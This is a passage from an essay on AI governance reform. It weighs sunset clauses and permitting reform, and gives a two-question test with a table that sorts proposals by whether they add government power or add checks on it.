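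A critic replied that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions, so a government that left companies alone could still militarise the technology. Rules that slowed commercial research would also slow the military, which depends on it. As evidence that officials can take safety seriously, the critic noted that the Biden administration had chosen Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher, for a senior post at its AI Safety Institute. That example is less convincing now, given what the next administration did to the institute.

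Tabarrok makes a strong case that a law may stop serving the people who campaigned for it. His case for leaving AI to companies is weaker, because he admits that their incentives are flawed too. His argument also weakens the case for general reform, since better staff would not fix a government's short-sightedness. If he is right, the most valuable reforms are those that change what politicians gain from foresight, and there is little evidence that anyone can bring them about.

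As a partial remedy, Forethought proposes that major new laws lapse unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, the international satellite network, began under interim agreements, and their temporary nature helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date also gives opponents a regular chance to end a good law, as supporters of the American tax credit for wind power found. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to laws that give governments new powers than to laws that limit power.

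### A test for sorting reforms

Defenders of reform can answer much of this by pointing to stronger courts, legislative oversight and transparency. These do little to speed up AI or help a leader seize control, and they make abuses easier to discover. But they can also delay useful action. Lawsuits have held up power lines that would have cut emissions, and a judge could likewise hold up an order to shut down a dangerous AI system.

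Two questions are enough to sort most proposals:

1. Does the reform let the government do more, or act faster? If so, it adds power.
2. Does it help people who do not answer to the government's leader to find out what it is doing, and to stop or reverse it? If so, it adds checks.

Some reforms remove checks in one place and add them in another. The permitting law makes approvals harder to challenge in court but also limits the federal government's ability to cancel a final permit, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

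| Reform | Power | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for power lines and data centres | Adds | Mixed |
| Quicker military purchasing of AI | Adds | No change |
| Replacing officials with AI | Adds | Removes |
| Lowering the Senate's 60-vote threshold | Adds | Removes |
| Technical advisers for Congress | Adds little | Adds |
| Job protection for ordinary officials | Adds some, by keeping experience | Adds |
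| An AI testing body that must publish its findings | Adds | Adds |
| An AI testing body that reports only to the president | Adds | No change |

Reforms that add only checks are the safest to fund, but they may not help much if nobody can enforce the rules. For AI, the best candidates usually add both checks and power. Before backing a reform that adds only power, a donor should imagine the politician they trust least using that power. If that is alarming, the donor can ask for a check in the same bill. For example, they could support faster hiring at a testing agency on condition that the agency sends its findings to Congress as well as to the White House.
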